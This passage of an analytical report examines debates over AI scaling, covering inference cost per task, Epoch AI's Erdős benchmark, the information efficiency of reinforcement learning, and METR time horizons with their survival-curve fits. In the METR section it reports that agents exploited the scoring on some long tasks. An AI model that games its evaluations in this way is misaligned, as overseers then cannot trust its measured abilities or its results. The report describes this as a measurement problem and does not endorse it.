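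Greenblatt labels the data on both charts as fake and uses them to illustrate the shape he expects. He also suspects, but has not measured, that progress in 2025 was mostly of the upward kind, and he allows for exceptions. He thinks some of the advances behind the gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad probably came from using much more inference relative to human cost. Where a computer can easily check the answers, he expects a long stretch of poor but useful returns, such as eight times the compute for twice the time horizon. At that rate, the AI's cost as a fraction of human cost rises fourfold each time the length of the task doubles.

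Ord replied the same day that Greenblatt was "on to something", though he wasn't sure that Greenblatt had found the right dividing line. METR had published curves of time horizon against spending for real models, and the early part of these curves looked even better than in Greenblatt's drawing. Judging by eye, Ord put some of the slopes at 5 or more, so doubling the compute would make the time horizon at least 32 times as long. Other features of the curves fitted Greenblatt's picture less well. The curves for OpenAI's models crossed, except for o1-preview, which did worse throughout, so a newer model could be cheaper at some task lengths and more expensive at others. Even when one model beat another at every budget, its best-value point could be more expensive, both in dollars and in dollars per hour of human work.

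Greenblatt answered that METR's curves are not Pareto frontiers. They record how an agent would have scored if it had been cut off early, and an agent that expects a large budget may leave an essential part of the task until near the end. He gave GPT-5 as an example. Ord accepted this point, which weakens his evidence from the crossing curves. It may also explain some of the steep slopes, since a run stopped halfway will often have produced no usable result. To settle the matter, METR would have to get the best performance it could out of each agent at each small budget, which Greenblatt said it might do at some point. His distinction is useful whatever those tests find, but neither of them had data to determine which kind of spending had driven progress.

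### Paying once for an answer

Ord grants that recurring costs matter little to someone with a single question. Once someone has proved a theorem, everybody can use the proof, so the inference that found it is a one-off cost, like training. This objection is compatible with Ord's curves. Even if each further gain costs many times more than the last, it could still be sensible to spend a very large sum on a problem that no cheap run can solve.

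Epoch AI published some evidence on this on 1 September 2026 in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, which introduces a benchmark of 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. The AI must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so that a computer can check it.

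Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, one for $218 and the other for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the paper on the benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom calculate that a 3% success rate at $300 an attempt means roughly $10,000 per solution.

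Astra also disproved a third conjecture during that run. Erdős posed it in 1931, and it was probably the oldest of his problems still open. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI tracked the model's spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. At Astra's actual prices, the disproof cost $405, so Epoch AI didn't count it.

Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once and used over $220,000 of compute.

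| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1, sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 74, graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126, primes that divide sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 548, trees inside dense graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
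| No. 571, how many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successful runs cost about $4,600, or 2% of the total. The rest went on failures, including 172 attempts at 56 conjectures that Astra never solved. No success cost more than $1,384, so these results are closer to the brute-force trial in Ord's log-x essay than to one enormous query solving what cheap ones can't. Astra made many attempts of moderate size, with a reliable checker and no way of knowing in advance which problems it could solve. A higher spending limit did help, since three of the five solved conjectures had no solution under $300.

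The extra attempts brought poor returns, as Ord would expect. Epoch AI puts the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, so with the extra attempts it spent eleven times as much to solve two and a half times as many problems. The three extra solutions cost over $60,000 each. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI didn't set up the extra attempts as a scaling experiment. The costs also include writing the proofs in Lean, which can be much more work than finding them. When a different OpenAI model resolved another Erdős conjecture, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Even at an average of about $44,000 each, the five solutions may be good value, since Bloom picked only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

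OpenAI has given a much lower price for similar work, saying that it solved ten major open problems for around $2,000 in tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices (Mint, *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't crack*, 2026). Such figures depend heavily on what they include. Epoch AI's own $220,000 would fall below $5,000 if it counted only the successful runs. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI developers announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the compute. Choosing the problem is also part of the expense. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable later proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces.

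Epoch AI's September scores were soon out of date. By 29 October 2026, its results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved. Many of those solutions were in OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. A better model, more compute per problem or both could explain the increase.

### Where the two sides part

Ord and his critics disagree about how much further training helps, how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and whether costs are rising or falling. Ord thinks the cheap gains from reinforcement learning are nearly over, while Denain thinks the evidence for such poor returns is weak and that better algorithms have probably improved them since o1. Astra's lead over four other models at the same $300 limit suggests that a new model can still bring gains that a bigger budget for the old one might not, but it doesn't show how much compute those gains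 took.

Task length matters because failed attempts cost money. Suppose an agent has a constant risk of failure per minute, as Ord proposed in May 2025, and succeeds at one-hour tasks half the time. It then succeeds at two-hour tasks a quarter of the time and at four-hour tasks one time in sixteen. A user who retries until a checker accepts the result needs an average of two attempts for a one-hour task and sixteen for a four-hour task. If every attempt runs its full course, each hour of finished work costs eight times as much on the four-hour task. If the risk falls during the task, as Ord now believes, the difference is smaller, and the straight stretch on Greenblatt's chart can extend further before it bends.

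Both sides accept that a given ability gets cheaper every year, but they disagree about the most capable agents. Ord suspects that these agents' cost per hour of human work is rising, while Greenblatt suspects it is roughly steady. A reader of the version on Redwood Research's site suggested testing this by checking whether the cost of inference on METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does.

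## How much more training can still buy

Ord ended his October 2025 essay on reinforcement learning (RL) by arguing that pretraining had stalled and RL was nearing its effective limit, so "we may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence". The revised version a month later, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, softened this to "may be losing the ability". It also allowed for a further increase in RL of 10 or 100 times, where the October essay had allowed for only 10.

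The claim is only about training. Ord thinks of inference as giving a model more time to solve a problem, not as making it more intelligent. Rising benchmark scores therefore don't refute the claim, since a score can rise because the company spends more on each answer or has found a better algorithm. To test the claim, an outsider needs to know how much a developer gains from a larger RL run and from a larger pretraining run.

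### One bit after ten thousand tokens

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord gives a theoretical reason to expect little from RL. He compares, in bits, how much information each kind of training gives a model to learn from. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token and is immediately shown the right one. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so identifying one takes about 16 bits. Only an untrained model can gain that much per token. Once a model has learned how common each token is, it can gain about 11 bits, and once it has seen trillions of tokens and can use the context, about 3. Ord checked the last figure against the size of GPT-4. Its trillion parameters can store about 3 × 10^13 bits and it trained on about 10^13 tokens, which leaves room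 for about 3 bits per token.

In RL on problems with checkable answers, the model writes a whole chain of thought and then gets at most one bit of information, which is whether the answer was right. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model, wrote about 12,000 tokens for each AIME problem. Pretraining on that many tokens would give a model about 36,000 bits.

The gap is wider for agents. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including the tokens it read, and Ord guesses that it wrote about a million. At that level of use, o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half.

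| Training signal | Tokens written per signal | Bits per signal | Bits per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction, late in pretraining | 1 | about 3 | 3,000,000 |
| AIME problem, first DeepSeek-R1 | 12,000 | at most 1 | 83 |
| AIME problem, DeepSeek-R1 of May 2025 | 23,000 | at most 1 | 43 |
| Agent task of about 1.5 human hours, o3 | about 1,000,000 | at most 1 | 1 |

A model gets the full bit only if it succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the average information per attempt is

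−p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

This comes to 0.47 bits at a 90% success rate and 0.08 bits at 99%, because the model learns little from a result it expected. Ord notes that this could be a problem for companies that want their agents to succeed more than 99% of the time, as many practical uses require.

### What a bit is worth

These figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn, and it may learn less. Ord acknowledges this and adds that a developer could give partial credit, though he doubts a model would get more than a few useful bits from it. He also grants that some bits are more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty forum comment is of little use, while a model can nearly always learn from being told whether it succeeded or failed.

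The strength of the argument depends on this last point. For a model to learn as much per token from RL on AIME problems as from pretraining, each bit from RL would have to be as useful as about 36,000 bits of ordinary text. This is more plausible than it sounds if the model already knows how to solve the problem but seldom uses that method. Suppose it has eight approaches to a type of problem and only one works. Identifying the right one takes three bits, whereas learning it from scratch would take far more.

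Some experimental evidence supports this. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes the usual form of RL as guess-and-check, in which the model trains on its own answers, weighted by their scores. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model from scratch to determine whether a string of 50 binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. Next-token prediction followed by RL did better than next-token prediction alone, although the reward depended only on the final token.

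Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, looked for the same effect in larger models. They trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems. For Qwen, they collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training and used a language model to sort the answers by approach. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three approaches, and the trained model used one of them, binary search, every time. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that was not among the original model's 16 answers, but a larger sample from the original model might have included some of these approaches.

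On mathematics, the trained models usually solved more problems than the original models on the first attempt, but fewer within 1,024 attempts. RL had made them more reliable at what they could already do but less likely to find unusual solutions. On BoxNet, a task the original Qwen model rarely got right, RL raised both the success rate on the first attempt, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%.

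If most of the gain from RL comes from choosing better among methods the model already knows, a few bits can be very valuable, but their value should fall as training continues. Once the model reliably picks its best method, RL has to teach it something new, and Ord's arithmetic applies more strongly. The experiments are consistent with this but are far too small to show when a leading model would reach that point.

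Ord thinks RL has succeeded because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's early game-playing programs became far better than people at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for a program to learn another. Pretraining taught models thousands of subjects that nobody had planned for. Ord therefore expects fewer surprises like those from GPT-3 and GPT-4, where the public discovered abilities that the developers didn't know about.

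Cheng and colleagues' results partly support this. The same mathematics training had opposite effects on Qwen and Gemma on many tasks outside mathematics. Adding programming problems improved Qwen's programming but did not help on every task. RL did transfer to other subjects, but success in mathematics did not reliably predict which ones.

### How steep the RL curve is

The information argument does not quantify how much a tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance. Ord estimates this from OpenAI's o1 charts, where the RL line is half as steep as the inference line. His 10,000-fold figure comes from that difference in slope.

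The objection that OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes has weakened since Ord first wrote. His revised essay reproduces a later version of the charts with relative compute marked, which confirms that both lines cover a hundredfold increase. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many FLOP either line represents. In his reply for Epoch AI, Denain also objects that Ord reads the slopes from only a few points, and that such trends often depend on details outsiders can't see.

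Denain's more important objection is that the slope depends on the algorithm. When OpenAI trained o1 and o3, RL was a small part of the total cost, so the company had little reason to make it efficient. He thinks developers have probably made RL considerably more efficient since then, largely through better and more varied training tasks.

His evidence comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, at Meta and several universities, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to compare RL recipes, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL. Denain reads their chart as showing that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, a widely used method from DeepSeek.

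Some of the improvements came from mundane fixes. The chips that generate a model's answers run different software from the chips that update its weights, and the small numerical mismatches between them interfere with training. Calculating the model's final layer at higher precision made the success rate level off at 61% instead of 52%. A developer that missed this fix would have measured poor returns and might have blamed RL itself.

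If a better training recipe doubled the slope of Ord's RL line, RL would scale as well as inference does. A gain of one GPT generation would then take about 1,000 times the RL compute instead of 1,000,000 times. That would still be out of reach for a company that already uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining, because its total training compute would have to rise about 500-fold. But a further tenfold increase in RL compute would bring a third of a generation instead of a sixth. Denain's objection could therefore double the gain from the next few increases.

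The comparison with o1 is loose, as Denain acknowledges, because ScaleRL used far less compute. The shape of the curve matters too. Ord extends a straight line, while Khatri and colleagues fit a curve that levels off:

score = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute, R0 the starting score and A the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. The researchers report a B of about 2 for ScaleRL. At that value, a model makes 80% of its possible gain at twice Cmid and 99% at ten times Cmid. Beyond that, more RL adds almost nothing, which is worse than Ord's straight line predicts.

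However, the formula holds the model and the training problems fixed, and companies change both. In the same study, a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the small one with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher ceiling. Allowing longer chains of thought also raised the ceiling, although it slowed progress at first. So a developer that reaches the limit of RL on one model can raise it by building a bigger model. *How to scale RL*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, makes the related point that, for now, RL scaling laws are best thought of as a way to get the most out of a given base model.

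Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight line and a levelling curve to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, and the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. They then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The run on mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line. The run that mixed mathematics and programming flattened, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning.

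Both studies therefore tested their forecasts over roughly a doubling of compute. Ord's 10,000-fold figure has more support than those tests provide, because OpenAI's curve for o1 and o3 covers that range. His millionfold figure goes a hundred times further, and nobody has published data for that range.

### What developers have disclosed since

Few companies have disclosed useful figures, and the clearest one predates Ord's essay. DeepSeek used 100,000 hours of chip time for the RL stage of R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor of R1. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. By that estimate, DeepSeek could have increased RL about 27-fold before it matched pretraining.

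In *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026), Meta published RL curves for a commercial model. The share of training problems the model solved rose linearly with the logarithm of RL compute, whether it had one attempt or sixteen. Its accuracy also improved smoothly on problems it had not seen in training. This is evidence from a second developer that RL gains continue in the pattern Ord described. However, Meta measured compute in training steps, and a step takes more compute when the model writes longer answers, so the chart can't confirm or refute his ratio.

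Meta also penalised the model for thinking too long. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by writing more, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, before improving further with longer answers. In Ord's account, RL improves models mainly through longer answers. Here it also shortened answers for a time, which reduces the compute needed for every later use of the model.

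### Whether pretraining has stalled

Ord's claim holds only if pretraining has also stopped producing worthwhile gains. His main evidence is GPT-4.5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which from OpenAI's point of view was "a big disaster". Continuing the hundredfold increases of earlier generations would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5, but OpenAI used less than it had for GPT-4.5.

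Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains this as a decision about where extra spending would improve the model most. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning techniques then let them cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, developers could now match a model that had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

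On this account, OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time and chips to run the experiments needed to apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. It scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could instead. If so, GPT-4.5 is a poor test of pretraining, because it had little reasoning training, while the smaller models it was compared with soon had a lot. But Epoch AI is inferring this from outside the company, and OpenAI would have behaved in much the same way if it had found pretraining disappointing.

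The estimates are rough. Epoch AI's $200 million figure for GPT-4.5 is illustrative, and in a footnote Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at around $500 million and GPT-4.5 only slightly lower. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, it used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* estimated that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and that GPT-4.5 used 100 to 200 times as much, which implies 3 to 6 × 10^26. If the DeepSeek figure is right, a strong reasoning model needed only about a seventh of GPT-4's pretraining compute. In that case better methods can replace much of the compute, but the comparison doesn't show what happens when a developer improves the methods and increases the compute together.

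Epoch AI expected the trend to reverse once RL was no longer a small part of the training budget. It predicted that OpenAI's next flagship would use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra has since appeared, but outsiders have no reliable estimate of training compute for it or for the other closed models of 2026, so they cannot check the prediction.

Pretraining has become more efficient. Meta says that nine months of work on model design, training methods and data let it reach the same ability with less than a tenth of the compute its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, needed. It based this on a scaling law fitted to small models. These savings come from better algorithms, which Ord has always allowed for, and do not show that adding compute improves models as much as it used to.

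### Ability without written reasoning

A model's ability to answer without writing any reasoning is closer to what Ord means by intelligence, because the company has not given the model extra time. Denain noted that this ability appears to be growing exponentially and that RL doesn't seem to be driving the growth.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports time horizons for models that must answer immediately. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes. The best models' time horizon of this kind has doubled about every 373 days, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 167 to 691 days. An earlier Redwood study, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, used only competition mathematics and found a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a doubling time of about nine months.

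The earlier study compares this with METR's time horizon for software tasks, where models may write as much as they like, which was doubling every four to six months in 2025. On this crude comparison, models' ability to answer immediately has been doubling about a third to two-thirds as often as their ability to work through a task. Much of the progress therefore depends on longer reasoning, as Ord argues, but a substantial part doesn't. The trend is evidence against the view that only thinking time has improved, but it is weaker evidence against Ord's narrower claim about compute, because better data and algorithms could have produced it without larger training runs.

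### Returning to pretraining

By February 2026 Ord expected developers to return to pretraining and combine it with RL and inference. His own estimates support this, since they imply that a company that multiplied all three by ten would gain a full GPT generation, half of it from pretraining and a sixth from RL. That gain is hard to reconcile with the claim that developers have lost the ability to turn compute into intelligence, unless they can't find enough good text to make a larger pretraining run worthwhile. In the same discussion he told a reader that scaling might in future be about half as big a deal as it had been, a much milder claim than the one he made in October.

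Early evidence suggests that pretraining and RL support each other. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of ten sizes on 11 compute budgets spanning a thousandfold range, then used RL to teach them to solve puzzles whose answers were sequences of moves. At any given size, models with more pretraining did better after RL. The largest pretraining budget was 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, more than 100,000 times smaller than GPT-4's, so the result is weak evidence about whether the benefit would survive a shortage of text.

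### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful measurement would be an RL training curve from a leading developer, with compute marked in FLOP. It would need to span at least two orders of magnitude, continue past the point where RL uses as much compute as pretraining, and include subjects the model had not trained on. Scores would also have to be reported at a fixed answer length, because otherwise gains from longer reasoning would count as gains from training. Ord's 10,000-fold figure would stand if the training curve were half as steep as the corresponding inference curve, but would fall to 100-fold if the two were equally steep.

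A test of pretraining would apply the same RL recipe to base models that differed only in how much pretraining they had received. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 differed in too many other ways to provide this test. The results would show whether a tenfold larger base model is still worth half a generation, and whether it increases the gain from each further step of RL, as experiments with small models suggest.

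Developers could release some of this with little effort. Meta has already published its curve against training steps, and it could convert the horizontal axis to compute by reporting how many tokens the model generated at each step and how much compute each token took.

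## Whether agents' success falls off with the length of a task

Failed attempts cost money, so the cost of completed work depends on how steeply agents' success rate falls as tasks get longer. Ord's constant-risk rule of May 2025 and the correction he accepted in February 2026 are both based on METR data.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which uses 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable human times, experts estimate the length.

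AI agents then attempt each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits a curve known as a log-logistic:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, T50 is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls around that length. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

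METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take about two hours for a freelancer or new hire who doesn't know the project. People often misread it as the time the agent works, but agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve one each.

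### Where the figures stand

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter and grew at the same rate. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks (*Time Horizon 1.1*), which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days.

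In March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake that had made its curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, was 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that this figure falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, almost entirely because Opus 4.6 did so well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

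On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The suite had only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and none was longer than 30 hours. With so few long tasks, there is very little data to show where a very capable model's success curve crosses 50%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers also judged at least 16% of the scored successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate because the agent had exploited the scoring.

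METR published new measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November 2026. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. This second-hand account gives no sign of a slowdown on tasks that a computer can mark. The models did worse where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

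### Ord's half-life

A time horizon gives one point on the curve of success rate against task length. Ord wanted to know the shape of the curve, and why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a 16-hour task by treating it as two eight-hour tasks in a row. His answer comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long machines, patients or radioactive atoms last. His constant risk of failure per human minute is what survival analysis calls a constant hazard rate, where the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment given success so far.

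Under a constant hazard rate, only the total length of the work matters. A 60-minute task is exactly as hard as six 10-minute tasks that the agent must all pass, so the chances multiply. If S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, then S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b). The only smoothly falling curve with this property is an exponential, and since S must be one half at T50, it is

S(t) = 0.5^(t / T50)

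T50 is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks succeeds at 81% of two-hour tasks and 66% of four-hour tasks.

The horizon for any other success rate p is the length t at which S(t) = p, which is T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is about a third of T50, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. Ord calculated that if the horizons doubled every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

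Ord reasoned that a long task is a chain of subtasks. If the agent must succeed at every one, and each has the same independent chance of failure, its success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task. He took the exponential's reasonable fit to the data as indirect evidence that agents work this way and are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, since an agent that could repair an early error might still complete the task. The inference is plausible but loose, because METR records only whether the final result passed. An agent that makes mistakes and never repairs them gets the same score as one that meets a step it could never have done.

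His evidence for the fit was modest. He laid exponential curves over METR's charts and judged that they fit about as well overall as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the exponential curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, against METR's estimate of 15. He called for a formal statistical comparison and did not claim that the failure rate was exactly constant.

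Ord also noticed that the people METR timed did not fit the rule. About half succeeded at 90-minute tasks, and more than 20% succeeded at 12-hour tasks. He wrote that a constant hazard rate would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but he mistakenly halved the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be 0.4%, and people outperform it by far more than he reported.

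### Hamilton's correction

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with the next simplest model in survival analysis, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

λ sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard rate changes. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If k is above 1, the risk rises with time, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the risk falls, as it does for infants, who are most likely to die soon after birth.

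Hamilton found k below 1 for every model and for the human testers. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for the humans. Better models had a lower hazard rate overall, but their k was not closer to the human value. In an update of 3 February, after METR released new data, he found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 roughly matched the humans' λ but not their k. He warned that he was estimating two related numbers from limited data, and that the figures for older models, which fail almost immediately, are especially doubtful.

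Ord accepted the correction the next day because k was significantly below 1 for every model. He describes the agents' values of k as clustered around 0.6. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a formula with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well as the same formula without it.

The Weibull formula can be written in terms of the 50% horizon, T50, as S(t) = 0.5^((t / T50)^k), which makes it easy to compare with Ord's first model. With k = 0.6, the predicted success rate on a task twice as long as T50 is 0.5^(2^0.6), or about 35%.

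| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Human (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of T50 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Half of T50 | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| T50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice T50 | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times T50 | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Eight times T50 | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The last figure agrees with the 20% or more that METR's human testers achieved at 12 hours, eight times their 50% horizon. A lower k raises success on tasks longer than T50 and lowers it on shorter ones. At k = 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range, success at twice T50 is 27%, which would be hard to tell from Ord's original 25% in data this noisy.

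The correction also changes how far developers must cut the hazard rate to double the horizon at every success rate. With k = 0.6, cutting it by about a third at every point is enough. Ord had argued that they must halve it whatever the shape of the curve, but that is true only when the rate is constant.

### A check against the 80% horizons

A constant hazard rate also predicts that the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 3, while k = 0.6 predicts a factor of 6.6. Kwa and colleagues reported a fivefold gap, which corresponds to a k of about 0.7. The table compares the predictions with METR's estimates for three AI models. The estimates for the first two come from the original task suite and those for Opus 4.6 from the larger one.

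| Model | 50% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | Predicted, constant hazard | Predicted, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 49 min |

The constant rate works well for the oldest model but badly for the newer two. For Opus 4.5 it overestimates the 80% horizon more than threefold. Even k = 0.6 gives too high a figure, but a k of about 0.48 would match. Ord had expected Hamilton's fit to show a k closer to the human value for this model, and was puzzled when it showed an ordinary one.

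METR's work on its own method suggests part of the answer. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, but a log-logistic curve allows for almost no such failures, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to accommodate them. This lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR tested this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. For recent models, other reasonable curves give 80% horizons up to twice as long. An adjustment of up to that size would put Opus 4.5's 80% horizon between 27 and 54 minutes, a range that includes the prediction for k = 0.6.

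The estimates are also very imprecise. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, so one model's ratio cannot determine k.

### Do agents get safer as they go?

Hamilton and Ord both describe the result as a risk that declines during a task. Hamilton suggests that agents succeed by overcoming problems along the way. But nobody has recorded when in a run the agents go wrong. The hazard rate comes from comparing success on short tasks with success on long ones, and at least two other effects could make it appear to fall.

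Ord himself described the first of these in May 2025. Suppose half the tasks in a suite are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the risk of failure is constant within each task. The agent's overall success rate would be 55% on one-hour tasks, 38% on two-hour tasks, 25% on four-hour tasks and 12.5% on eight-hour tasks. A Weibull curve with k = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 72 minutes matches all four figures to within about one percentage point. The decline slows because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks at the longer lengths, so almost all its remaining successes are on easy tasks, where success falls more slowly. Ord pointed out that mixing people of different abilities could flatten the human curve in the same way.

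METR's data contain a mixture of this kind. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts would all have succeeded on only one task in 64. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A slightly mechanistic theory* suggests that this split arises because only some subtasks are at the threshold where an agent can occasionally do them. The tasks also differ in subject matter. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0% on tasks of two to four hours because that range had just six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and developers were cautious about training models in that area.

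Errors in timing have a similar effect. They mix easy and hard tasks at the same measured length, which makes the curve look flatter than it is. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. METR tried to remove this noise statistically and refitted a Weibull curve to Opus 4.6's results. The 50% and 80% horizons imply a k of about 0.5 in the original fit and about 0.66 in the adjusted one. METR stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain, but taken at face value, it explains about a third of the departure from a constant hazard rate.

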